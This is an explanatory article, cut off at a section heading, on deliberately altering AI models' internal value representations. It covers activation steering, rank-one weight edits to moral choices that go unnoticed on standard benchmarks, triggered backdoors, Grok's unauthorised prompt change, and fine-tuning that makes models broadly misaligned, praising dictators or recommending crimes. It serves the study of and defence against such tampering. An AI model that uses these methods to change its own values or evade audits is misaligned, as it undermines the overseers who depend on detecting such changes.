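# Adversarial modification of an AI model's internal value representations

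## What a value representation is and what counts as altering one

Adversarial modification of an AI model's internal value representations means deliberately changing, without authorisation, the patterns inside a trained model that shape what it favours and refuses. The models are mostly large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Developers train them on a very large body of text, then train them further to answer helpfully and decline certain requests. A model's preferences emerge from this training, not from rules written into the program, and are stored somewhere among billions of numbers. Someone with access to those numbers, or to the data and software around them, may be able to change what the model favours without affecting its fluency or knowledge.

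The subject draws on computer security, which has long dealt with tampering, and on interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. It needs both because an auditor cannot find a changed preference by looking for an altered line of code, and a change in behaviour does not by itself show what somebody changed.

### Weights, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. It does this through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and numbers called weights determine how that computation runs. Training sets the weights, which are then saved in a file and don't change in response to what users type. A model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion weights.

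Activations are the numbers that the model produces along the way, and they differ with every input. The model works in layers, often several dozen, and at each layer it holds a list of some thousands of numbers (a vector) for every token in the text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the layers of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, as reading from and writing to a shared running total. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. If *h* stands for the running total, and one leaves out a rescaling step, a layer does this:

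*h* after the layer = *h* before the layer + attention output + MLP output

So the activations at layer twenty are the numbers for the original token plus everything the first twenty layers added. If an attacker adds a vector at a middle layer, it stays in the sum, and every later layer receives it as input. The attacker can edit the weights so that a layer adds the vector itself, or leave the weights alone and insert the vector while the model runs.

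### How researchers find a direction

Individual units in these networks tend to respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers look at directions instead. A layer's activations are a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, and researchers hope that some property, such as hostility or honesty, increases as the point moves along the arrow.

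The simplest way to find one needs only averages. A researcher collects examples that have the property and examples that lack it, runs both sets through the model, and records the activations at some layer:

direction = mean activation on examples with the property − mean activation on examples without it

The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as being English sentences of similar length. It leaves the property and anything else that differs between the sets, so the choice of examples matters.

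Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, followed this procedure for moral goodness. They took 48 sentences about good deeds (in one, the narrator smuggles clean water into a war-torn city) and 48 about bad ones, and computed the difference of means at each layer in nine open-weight models. To score a new sentence, they took the inner product of its activations with this direction, multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. To check that the scores measured moral goodness, they compared them with human ratings. The scores correlated with ratings of 464 moral scenarios that had not been used to compute the direction, but not with ratings of the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather.

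Researchers in this area often use a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. They usually keep it very simple, often a single weighted sum, because a complex probe can fit noise and so appear to find a property that the activations don't encode.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents a model's activations using a few active units from a very large set, then rebuilds the activations from those units. The units, called latents, often match concepts people can name, and each has its own direction in activation space. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

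All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a straight direction. Barez and colleagues consider this an approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples in which a model represents a concept on a curved surface or across several interacting subspaces.

### Two conditions

A value representation is a pattern in a model's weights or activations that meets two conditions. First, the pattern varies with what the model favours or refuses, so those preferences can be read from it. Second, changing the pattern changes the model's choices. Barez and colleagues set the same two conditions for a feature, their general term for an internal representation of a concept. A feature's activation must be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept.

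The second condition is there because reading is cheap. Suppose a probe can tell from a model's activations, with high accuracy, whether a request is dangerous. The information might be left over from earlier processing, and no later layer may ever use it. Or the probe may have latched on to something that merely accompanies danger, such as certain vocabulary. In either case an attacker who erased the pattern would leave the model's refusals untouched, and a defender who checked that it was intact would learn nothing about whether the refusals were. (Unused information can still help a defender in another way. A probe that only has to flag a suspicious input needs the information to be present, and it does not matter whether the model acts on it.)

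To test the second condition, researchers intervene. They can add a vector to the activations and watch the output, or they can take the property out. Removal works by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along the direction *w*:

new *h* = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*

If the model's choices change, that is evidence that the model was using the information. If they don't change, the test is inconclusive, because the model may also store the same information elsewhere.

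Any large enough disturbance will change what a model does, so the effect must also be specific to the value in question. When Cho and colleagues intervened on their moral direction, the models' moral ratings agreed less with human ratings, while ratings on unrelated scales did not change consistently. Removing the component once did not give reliable results, so they had to subtract it twice, which reverses the component instead of deleting it.

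Cho and colleagues measured how models rate sentences, and a model could rate cruelty accurately and still help a user commit it. Their direction meets both conditions for moral ratings, but their experiments do not show whether it also governs what the model does on request. Wang and colleagues' evidence comes closer to choices, since steering GPT-4o along a latent they labelled "toxic persona" produced malicious answers to ordinary questions.

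### Whether there is a single store

There are decent reasons to doubt that a language model's values are all kept in one place. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that no single static vector can describe them accurately. On its account, the values a model expresses depend jointly on its weights, its context and the reasoning it produces before answering, so the same weights will express different values if the prompt or the reasoning changes.

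Experiments by Cho and colleagues support the same conclusion. They wrote sentences in which moral content and grammatical correctness varied independently. People's ratings of the two correlated at only 0.05, but several open-weight models confused them. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, and gave a comparable sentence about funding clean water 9.29. Its estimates of what objects cost correlated at 0.73 with moral ratings and at only 0.24 with actual prices. The effect ran mostly in one direction, with moral ratings staying close to human ones while ratings of other kinds of "good" shifted toward morality. The closed models in the study did not confuse grammar with morality, though some, including GPT-5.4 nano, did confuse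 price with morality.

A model may not represent even a well-studied disposition in a single place. Researchers can make a model more or less likely to refuse requests by manipulating one direction, but Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show that the direction is the only one involved or that it fully captures refusal. Other structures that nobody has identified, spread across several layers, may also represent it.

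"Values" may be a convenient name for many loosely connected dispositions. If so, only narrower claims are defensible, though they are still worth making. An experimenter can name a disposition, such as refusing to write malware, identify an internal pattern, and show that altering the pattern changed the disposition over a stated set of inputs. This does not require the model to store its values in one place. Claiming that an attacker "rewrote the model's values" would require testing a wide range of choices and finding that they changed together.

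An attacker does not need a central store of values, because they often want to change only one disposition. The defender has a harder task, since finding no tampering in one direction leaves the others unchecked. Entanglement might help the defender slightly. If a model's moral direction also affects its ratings of grammar and price, a crude edit to that direction would probably disturb those ratings too, and a careful test could detect the changes.

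### Instructions, beliefs, priorities and the link to output

A changed priority is only one possible reason for a model to start giving different answers. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (Ji, 2026) uses the case of a community group that has promised to run a workshop for four people but could instead run a different one, which it has not promised, for seven. A model that used to recommend keeping the promise might now recommend the larger workshop, and this switch could have causes other than a changed priority.

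Somebody may have changed the model's instructions. Chatbot operators place a system prompt, a block of text that users normally do not see, before every conversation, and it might now include an instruction to put numbers first. The model itself has not changed, and restoring the old prompt would bring back the old answer.

The model may hold a different factual belief. It might no longer register that the group made a promise, or it might misread the number of people. Two of Ji's models sometimes mistook a room number for the number of beneficiaries by accident, and in one group of test cases all 32 wrong answers coincided with a misread number. In the model's output, such an error looks the same as a preference for the wrong workshop. An attacker can also cause one deliberately, because methods exist for rewriting a single factual association in a language model's weights.

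An alteration may change the priority itself. In one of Ji's experiments, the model chooses the option with the higher score, which is the number of people the option helps plus a bonus if the group has promised it. Training set the bonus for an ordinary promise at about 12, so a rival option had to help at least 13 more people to win. After Ji lowered the bonus to 2.5, the models chose the rival option over an ordinary promise when it helped at least three more people. Their accuracy on the factual questions (which option has the stronger commitment, which helps more people) did not change. This is a change of priority in the strict sense, because the models assessed the facts as before but gave less weight to ordinary promises.

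The last possibility is that the priority survives but no longer affects the output. Ji's other main experiment shows how easy it is to mistake this for a change of values. A small network answered three questions about each pair of workshops: which to choose, which keeps the promise, and which helps more people. Ji overwrote the weights that marked the first question with a copy of those that marked the third. The share of conflicts in which the network chose the larger group, regardless of the order of the options, rose from 0% to 100%, and its factual accuracy stayed perfect. When asked for a recommendation, the edited network was answering the factual question of which workshop helps more people, without weighing promises against numbers. This made it look as if it had come to put numbers first. Ji exposed the difference by scoring the same answers against a subtler policy, which keeps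 a promise when the alternative helps only one or two more people, and finding that the edited network never kept the promise in those cases.

Ji's two checks, asking the factual questions separately and varying the size of the trade-off, should carry over to larger models, but the clean separation may not. Ji's networks were small, and for the experiment on priorities Ji built the trade-off into a few visible weights. In a full language model, a single edit could easily change beliefs, priorities and the link to output together.

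### The boundary case of Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated topics. According to a public statement from xAI, which VentureBeat reproduced, somebody made "an unauthorized modification" to the Grok response bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The statement said that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI reversed the modification, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), and promised to publish its system prompts.

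xAI's statement does not mention the model's weights, but it is fairly safe to infer that they stayed the same, since xAI said the prompt had changed and directed its remedies mostly at prompts. In a second episode, in July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI traced the cause to an update in the software feeding the bot, which it explicitly called "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", as quoted by Wccftech.

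The May incident falls outside this definition, even though it was unauthorised and changed the values that Grok expressed to the public. Somebody altered the text that the model received, not a value representation, and the model responded to the new text much as it would have at any other time.

A new prompt changes a model's activations, because activations depend on the input, so a difference in activations cannot be the criterion for whether someone has altered the model. A better test is to hold the whole input fixed, including the system prompt, and compare the model's choices before and after the suspected change. If the choices differ by more than the usual randomness in the model's answers, someone has changed the model or the software that runs it. Otherwise, the change in behavior came from the input.

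### What the attacker can reach

Changes to a model or its running software differ by where the attacker gets in. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) sort ways of adjusting a model without retraining it by the access each one needs. Changing the input requires only the ability to send text, while changing activations or weights requires access to the model's internals, and changing the scores for the next token requires access to those scores. They conclude that methods needing access to internals or scores apply only to open-weight models. This is reasonable for well-meaning users trying to make models safer, who are their subject, but it understates the risk from attackers. An employee or an intruder on the servers can have the same access to a closed model, and the May incident at xAI shows that internal review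 does not always stop someone with access.

The table adds the routes that involve training. An adapter, in the second-to-last row, is a small file of extra weights that software loads alongside a model to specialise it. The last row lists the prompt for comparison.

| What the attacker can reach | What they change | Whether the change lasts | Always on or triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | Yes, once training has turned the examples into weights | Either; a trigger requires examples that tie it to the unwanted behaviour |
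| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training on chosen examples | Yes, until someone retrains or replaces the model | Either |
| Stored weights | The numbers in the model file, directly | Yes, and every later copy of the file carries it | Always on in the simplest edits; a trigger takes a more selective one |
| Running system | Activations or next-token scores, during computation | Only while the altered software runs; the model file stays clean | Always on, unless the software first checks the input |
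| Attached component, such as an adapter | Extra weights that act together with the original ones | As long as the component stays attached | Either |
| Prompt only (outside the definition) | The text the model receives | As long as the text stays in place | Either |

A defender has to look in different places for lasting and temporary changes. Comparing the model file with a copy known to be unaltered can reveal an edit to the stored weights. It will miss a vector that the serving software adds at run time, because the file itself is unchanged.

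Triggers cause a different difficulty with the two conditions. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A model with a backdoor can make the same choices as the original on every input a tester thinks to try, and its internal readings on those inputs may match as well. The altered pattern takes effect only when the trigger is present, and normally only the attacker knows the trigger.

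## Editing the weights that set a model's priorities

An attacker who can write to a model file could in principle change a priority by changing the numbers that encode it. Finding those numbers is the hard part. Ji's workshop model is the easiest starting point because these numbers are directly visible in it.

### A trade-off with its weights exposed

Ji's model has two parts. A small transformer reads descriptions of two workshops and infers, for each one, how many people it would help and whether the group has made no commitment to run it, an ordinary promise or a formal pledge. A second part, the readout, gives each workshop a score and recommends the one that scores higher:

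*s* = *n* + *w*

Here *n* is the number of people helped and *w* is the weight of the commitment (the bonus mentioned earlier), which is zero when there is no commitment. Ji fitted the readout to decisions that always honoured the stronger commitment, which gave weights of about 12.04 for a promise and 24.07 for a pledge.

The edit reduced the weight on a promise from 12.04 to 2.5 and the weight on a pledge from 24.07 to 4.5. Before the edit, a promised workshop for three people scored 15.04, and no alternative in the tests helped enough people to beat it. After the edit, it scores 5.5, which beats an unpromised workshop for five people but loses to one for six. A pledge to help three people scores 7.5 after the edit, enough to beat helping six people but not eight. In Ji's records, one of the edited models made exactly these four decisions, whereas before the edit it had kept the commitment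 every time.

Ji finalized the edits before scoring anything, then tested them on six copies of the model, each with a text reader trained from a different random starting point. The smaller workshop helped one, three, five or seven people, and the larger one helped between one and six more. Every case appeared twice, with the labels A and B swapped, and a choice counted only if the model picked the same workshop both times. For comparison, Ji also made random changes of the same overall size to the two weights, and tried a shortcut that recommends the larger workshop every time it is asked for a recommendation.

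| Version of the model | Kept a promise when the rival helped 1–2 more | Dropped a promise when the rival helped 3–6 more | Kept a pledge when the rival helped 1–4 more | Dropped a pledge when the rival helped 5–6 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Promise weight lowered | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both weights lowered | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Shortcut to the larger workshop | 0% | 100% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
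| Random changes of equal size | 56.7% | 47.5% | 97.9% | 6.7% |

Lowering only the promise weight changed decisions about promises but not about pledges. Lowering both weights switched all of the targeted promise cases and 83.3% of the targeted pledge cases; the remaining pledge cases didn't switch because of misread room numbers. The unedited model dropped 8.3% of promises, which must also be due to reading errors, because a weight of 12 was high enough to keep the promise in every correctly read test case.

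The edit left factual accuracy unchanged, at 98.6% on which workshop had the stronger commitment and 95.4% on which helped more people. The design guaranteed this, because the factual answers come from the text reader and the edit changed only the readout.

The edit's one side effect was to make the recommendation depend on the order of the options in 36 cases. The old weights gave a pledge an advantage over a promise equal to helping twelve more people, and the new ones reduced that to two. A pledge to help three people and a promise to help five now both score 7.5, and the software breaks ties by choosing whichever option comes first. Changing a weight to shift one trade-off will also shift others, because the weight enters every comparison that involves its commitment. One can work out these effects on paper when there are two visible weights, but would have to search for them in a language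 model.

### Copying the answer to a different question

It is possible to get much the same headline result without touching any trade-off. Ji did so in the experiment with three questions about each pair of workshops, which used twelve small networks. A flag indicates the current question. The first layer adds a contribution from the workshop descriptions to one from the flag, and the flag's contribution is just a column of stored weights, one column per question:

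scores for A and B = *V* tanh(*Wx* + *u* + *a*) + *c*

In this formula, *x* encodes the two workshops, *u* is the column for the current question, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The remaining letters are weights that all three questions share, so only *u* separates a recommendation from a factual answer.

After Ji copied the column for "which helps more people?" over the recommendation column, the two questions had to give identical scores for every pair of workshops, including any mistakes. Ji calls this "task substitution".

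The controls at first suggested that this was a precise edit of values. Copying the column produced a switch in 100% of conflicts, compared with 0.28% for random changes of the same size to the same column. The random changes also cut accuracy to 91.1% on easy cases in which the promised workshop was also the larger one, while copying the column left it at 100%.

Scoring the networks against the subtler policy removed that impression. In close cases, where the alternative to the promise would help only one or two more people, the networks with the copied column kept no promises, while the unedited networks kept all of them and the randomly altered ones kept 96.7%. In one case, a network with the copied column gave up a promised workshop for four people to help five.

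An auditor who asked only lopsided questions, with one person on one side and five on the other, could not tell the copied column from a lowered promise weight. In use, though, the model with the lowered weight would still keep its promises in close cases, while the model with the copied column would not take promises into account at all.

### What an edit should change and what it should leave alone

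To show that an edit changed a priority, researchers must write down, before making it, the policy the model follows now and the one it is supposed to follow afterwards. The edited model should switch to the new policy where the two disagree, behave as before where they agree, and still get the facts right. Ji allowed each control score to fall by at most five percentage points.

When each question is asked with the options in both orders, a model that always answers "B" picks the larger group half the time, which could be mistaken for a partial change in its priorities. It scores zero under the rule that a model must choose the same group in both orders.

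The test also separates better edits from worse ones. In an earlier pilot, Ji trained pairs of tiny networks from a shared starting point, one to put promises first and the other to put numbers first, and then moved the first network's weights toward the second's. For comparison, Ji moved the weights the same distance along a gradient, the direction one step of ordinary training would take. At one distance, the move toward the other network switched the choice in every case where the rival helped four more people and in none of the closer cases. Factual accuracy stayed perfect. The gradient step switched the choice in 97.9% of all conflicts and made the network 14.8 points worse at telling which group was larger. At twice the distance, the network edited along the gradient identified the promised workshop only 39.1% of the time.

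The cleaner method needs a second model that already has the priorities an attacker wants, so the attacker would have to train one first. The gradient baseline used a single crude step, and Ji notes that a multi-step method could behave differently.

A pilot study with an image detector suggests also checking, as a control, whether a simpler change would have the same effect. Editing three stored numbers raised how many small bottles, cups and bowls the detector found from 3 to 9 out of 43. Ji then got the same detections by leaving the model alone and rescaling its confidence scores. The edit had made the detector report objects on weaker evidence, and false alarms for those classes rose from 15 to 24.

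The study has a single author, Ji, who used a language-model assistant that both proposed the edit in the column-copying experiment and designed its evaluation. Ji describes the study as exploratory. The column-copying runs were unblinded, and the scoring against the subtler policy came after the fact. In the promise-weight experiment, the six copies have different text readers but share the same readout, so they provide little evidence about whether another training run would have produced weights as tidy as 12 and 24. The most important limitation is that Ji designed the trade-off into the model and knew which two numbers to change.

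Ji has proposed a blinded follow-up in which a separate editor must find the change without having seen the test cases. It has not reached the editing stage. Three attempts to train small models that read the full text and reliably follow either policy fell short of Ji's 90% threshold, apparently mostly because what the models learned did not carry over to new phrasings.

### Looking for such a weight in a language model

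A language model has no weight labelled "promise", so anyone who wants to make Ji's kind of edit to such a model must first find which weights to change. Recent work gives an idea of how hard that is.

Ji's study belongs to a line of research called weight-space programming, in which a language model reads and rewrites another network's weights without training it. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term in November 2026. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), their report includes an edit to 0.016% of the weights of a small Qwen model that raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) relays a criticism that the edit only stopped the model from getting stuck in loops, and that the gain shrinks sharply when the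 model samples its words differently. If so, the score rose for a reason other than the obvious one, a gain in mathematical skill, and the result resembles that of the copied column, where the obvious explanation was also wrong.

Reading weights is also harder than the early results suggested. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of small image classifiers, with no tools and no way to run the networks. In a network trained on a standard set of animal and vehicle pictures, Claude correctly found that the ten outputs fell into two groups. When Ahmed moved the vehicles to different output positions, Claude still found the groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it relied on the usual label order. The MIT group's system had trouble with sycophancy, a trait closer to values. According to Ahmed, it could not tell from the weights alone which of two language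 models was sycophantic, though it could when it was able to inspect their attention patterns.

Goworek and colleagues had more success with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on small game-playing networks, which Astra could both write and read. These networks were compiled programs in which a few weights switched explicit rules on or off. Nobody can write down such rules for recognising handwritten digits, and on that task Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. Ji's readout is clearly a case of explicit rules. A language model's sense of when to break a promise is probably more like digit recognition, though nobody has shown this directly.

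The broadest test so far is *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a set of 42 tasks. Its scoring partly resembles the selectivity test, because it multiplies the gain on the target by a penalty for damage elsewhere. A ten-point drop on an unrelated benchmark cuts the score by a fifth. On the repair tasks, which include removing sycophancy from a language model, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404 out of 1. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.571, but on only nine of the thirteen tasks. Marasini and colleagues conclude that such agents "cannot yet patch language models". The agents did no better than chance at distinguishing a blocked skill from one the model had never learned.

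These scores are not very reassuring. The benchmark is designed to measure whether agents understand weights, so under its rules they cannot train the network and face tight limits on how often they can run it. An attacker need not follow either restriction and can fine-tune the model.

### Rank-one editing

The best-known method for making targeted changes to a language model is rank-one model editing (ROME). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and showed how to use it to overwrite a single fact, such as the city in which the Space Needle stands.

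The method changes one weight matrix, in the MLP of one layer. The change has a simple form, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes as the product of a column vector *u* and a row vector *v*ᵀ:

*W*′ = *W* + *u v*ᵀ

To see what this does, feed the edited matrix an input *x*:

*W*′*x* = *Wx* + *u* (*v* · *x*)

The edited layer computes its original output, then adds the vector *u*, scaled by how closely the input matches *v*. If *v* matches the activations produced when the model reads "Space Needle" but few others, the layer adds *u* for that phrase and barely changes its output on other inputs. With a suitable *u*, later layers then produce "Paris".

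Meng and colleagues arrived at this form by treating the matrix as a memory that returns a stored value when given a key. The key is the layer's typical activity at the last token of the subject's name. The value is an output that makes the model give the new answer. They then looked for the change to the matrix that would return the new value for that key while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution of the form *u v*ᵀ.

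Meng and colleagues tested their edits on 10,000 factual statements with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the edited model gave the target answer 99.8% of the time. They also tested rephrasings of the statement and unrelated facts, since a good edit should carry over to rephrasings and leave unrelated facts unchanged. These are the same two criteria as in Ji's test, applied to facts.

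A rank-one edit can alter every number in a matrix, but two vectors describe the change completely. In a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, 8,000 numbers are enough to specify changes to all 16 million. This regularity is unusual, so it can help defenders detect edits. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* uses it as a clue to which layers were edited.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit with a procedure called causal tracing. They ran a model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually made it get the answer wrong. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original activations at one point in the network. If the right answer came back, that point had been carrying the fact. Across 1,000 facts, they found large effects in middle layers at the last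 token of the subject's name, and they used this to decide where to edit.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that where a model appears to store a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. The study took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and measured the tracing effect for each fact at several layers and, separately, how well ROME worked there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the layer raised the total only to 94.8%. At the layer ROME normally uses for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative.

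They then changed the task to see whether a connection would appear, since location might matter more for erasing a fact, or strengthening one the model already has, than for replacing one. Across these variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change in probability at every layer they tried except the last. They hypothesize that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. This fits with the way a transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, since a large enough vector can outweigh several smaller ones whichever layer adds it.

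If values behave like facts in this respect, an attacker would not need to know where a model stores a priority in order to change it. A defender who located the priority with a probe and then watched only that layer could miss an edit made elsewhere. A successful edit would also be poor evidence of where the original computation happens. But this may not hold for values. Hase and colleagues used short factual sentences in English and models of up to six billion parameters, and they warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

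### Applying fact edits to moral choices

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, applied methods designed for editing facts to moral choices. ROME, one of these methods, edits facts expressed as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "located in" and "Seattle". They replaced the subject with a situation and the object with the model's behaviour. In one situation, a student discusses who did what in a group project, and the edit determines whether the model shares the credit or exaggerates its own part.

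Their benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets. In tests on nine open-weight models, ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning were effective at moving the chosen answer in either direction, toward better or worse behaviour. A single edit also shifted the model's accuracy on other moral scenarios. (They tested closed models too, but only by putting the new behaviour into the prompt, which leaves the model itself unaltered.)

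Huang and colleagues also checked whether anybody would notice. After malicious ROME edits, Llama-3-8B's accuracy went from 62.20% to 61.76% on a set of yes/no knowledge questions, and from 85.20% to 84.56% on a test of drawing inferences from text. They conclude that such edits are stealthy, and a defender who relied on those benchmarks would indeed see nothing. (The study also gives the model 99.60% on grade-school mathematics before any edit. For a model of that size, told to give only the number, this looks too high, so I would not lean on that column.)

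This is the closest evidence for edits to values in an ordinary language model, but it does not establish that a priority changed. ROME stores an association between a situation and a response, which may be closer to memorising an answer than to giving honesty less weight. Memorisation is a weaker explanation for the wider shift, but that shift could still have a mundane cause. Many of the datasets have two possible answers in equal proportion, so a model that had started giving the same answer to everything would score around 50%, which would look like a moral collapse. The study mainly measures the success of the edit, accuracy on moral questions and general ability. To settle the question, one would also want Ji's other checks on whether the model still reads the facts of each dilemma correctly and whether close cases stay the same when only lopsided ones should change.

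### Weight editing as a defence

The same techniques can make a model harder to misuse. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted models to stop obeying instructions to state falsehoods or produce sexist content. Whoever controls the system prompt can delete a rule against either, but changing the prompt doesn't undo an edit to the weights.

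They wrote pairs of prompts with the same content and opposite instructions, such as a question with a request for either a false answer or a true one. They ran the model on both and recorded which of each layer's inputs were more active under the bad instruction. They then scored each weight by multiplying its size by that difference in activity, and rescaled the highest-scoring 4% in each matrix. The procedure requires no training, and nobody has to identify where honesty is stored, which may be an advantage given what Hase and colleagues found.

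They tested the edit on five small models from different families. On one benchmark of instructed lying, the average share of honest answers rose from 63.0% to 84.9%, and on another from 54.5% to 79.4%. An answer counted as honest if it matched the unedited model's answer to the plain question. Activation steering, which adds a vector while the model runs, was the best alternative on average, with 78.7% and 74.8%. The edit's lead over the best alternative for each model was statistically significant on three of the five. In the second application, sexist answers fell from 57.9% to 24.3%, and to 11.9% with a fairness instruction in the system prompt as well.

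The selectivity test is useful for assessing the edits' side effects. The edited models became less likely to make false statements even when the request was legitimate, as in fiction. Compliance with such requests dropped by 8 to 29 percentage points on four models, mostly because they corrected the facts instead. The edits against sexism made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text and lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by 0.5 to 5.4 points. They also made two of the models less likely to follow harmless instructions about style.

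In multi-turn conversations, the edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of honest answers from 21.4% to 90.3% but lowered Falcon3-3B's from 58.4% to 51.3%.

The edit probably did not make the models value honesty more. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that it had no effect on lies the model tells because of an incentive rather than an order. On Llama, their edit against sexism, which they built without any prompts about lying, also made the model more honest when ordered to lie. They infer that part of what they removed is a shared mechanism for following orders of this kind. That would be a change in obedience, and it would explain why the models also followed harmless instructions less well.

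They also ran the lying edit in reverse, amplifying the selected weights instead of weakening them. Llama-3.1-8B lied about 12 percentage points more often, but it became visibly less fluent and its accuracy on neutral questions fell by 7 points. Telling the model to lie worked better. This version is a weak attack, though an altered weight, unlike an instruction to lie, isn't visible in the prompt.

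The defence assumes that no adversary can modify or replace the weights. That is reasonable against a user who can only type prompts, but it excludes attackers who can edit the weights, the subject of this section. Anyone with write access to the model file can undo the edit or make a different one on top of it. If the model is open-weight, an attacker doesn't need to change the file, because they can still download the unedited original.

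## Changing values through training data and fine-tuning

An attacker can fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour they want without having to find the weights that set a priority. The training procedure determines which weights change, so the attacker does not control what else changes, and the side effects can be much larger than the intended effect.

### How examples move weights

Each training example pairs a prompt *x* with an answer *y*. The software measures how badly the model predicts the answer with a number called the loss:

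loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. For every weight, the software computes how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. This set of slopes is the gradient. It then moves each weight a small step the other way:

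new weight = old weight − η × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate η sets the step size. After many such steps, the model gives the training answers a high probability. The procedure favours whatever changes raise the probability of the examples fastest, because it has no term for topic or intention.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on requests for code, answered with code that contains hidden security flaws. It could learn just to insert flaws whenever someone asks for code, or it could learn more broadly to write more like someone who wishes the reader harm. The original training text contains many malicious characters, so the model may already have an internal direction that represents them, and later layers may already respond to it. If so, a small push along that direction would make flawed code noticeably more likely.

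Suppose one unit of change along the broad direction raises the log-probability of flawed code three times as much as one unit along the narrow direction. Plain gradient descent moves along each direction in proportion to its effect, so it moves three times as far along the broad one. Each of those units also has three times the effect, so the broad direction accounts for nine times as much of the increase. Answers on other topics also depend on the broad direction, so they change too.

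Some evidence suggests that real training behaves like this. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of training models against their own beliefs, Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that models learn the broad solution because it is easier for the training algorithm to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to look for a solution that left general behaviour intact. They found no strong runs that fitted the examples about as well and behaved better elsewhere. They tested only one task, and their schedules may have missed a narrow solution.

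### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code, and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) describes such a model as praising dictators and recommending crimes. Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions they had selected, and 6% on 48 they had preregistered. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

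In a control dataset, Betley and colleagues kept the same vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. Models trained on this version showed little of the broad misalignment. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, which probably depends on what the examples imply about whoever is answering. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI, they also trained GPT-4o on secure code, and it did not become misaligned.

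Wang and colleagues then showed that code was not essential. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields caused broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which helps an attacker because reviewers are less likely to notice them.

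Safety training did not protect GPT-4o, since a version that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned without any malicious text to imitate. Because a score carries so little information, they suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents.

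### The "toxic persona" latent

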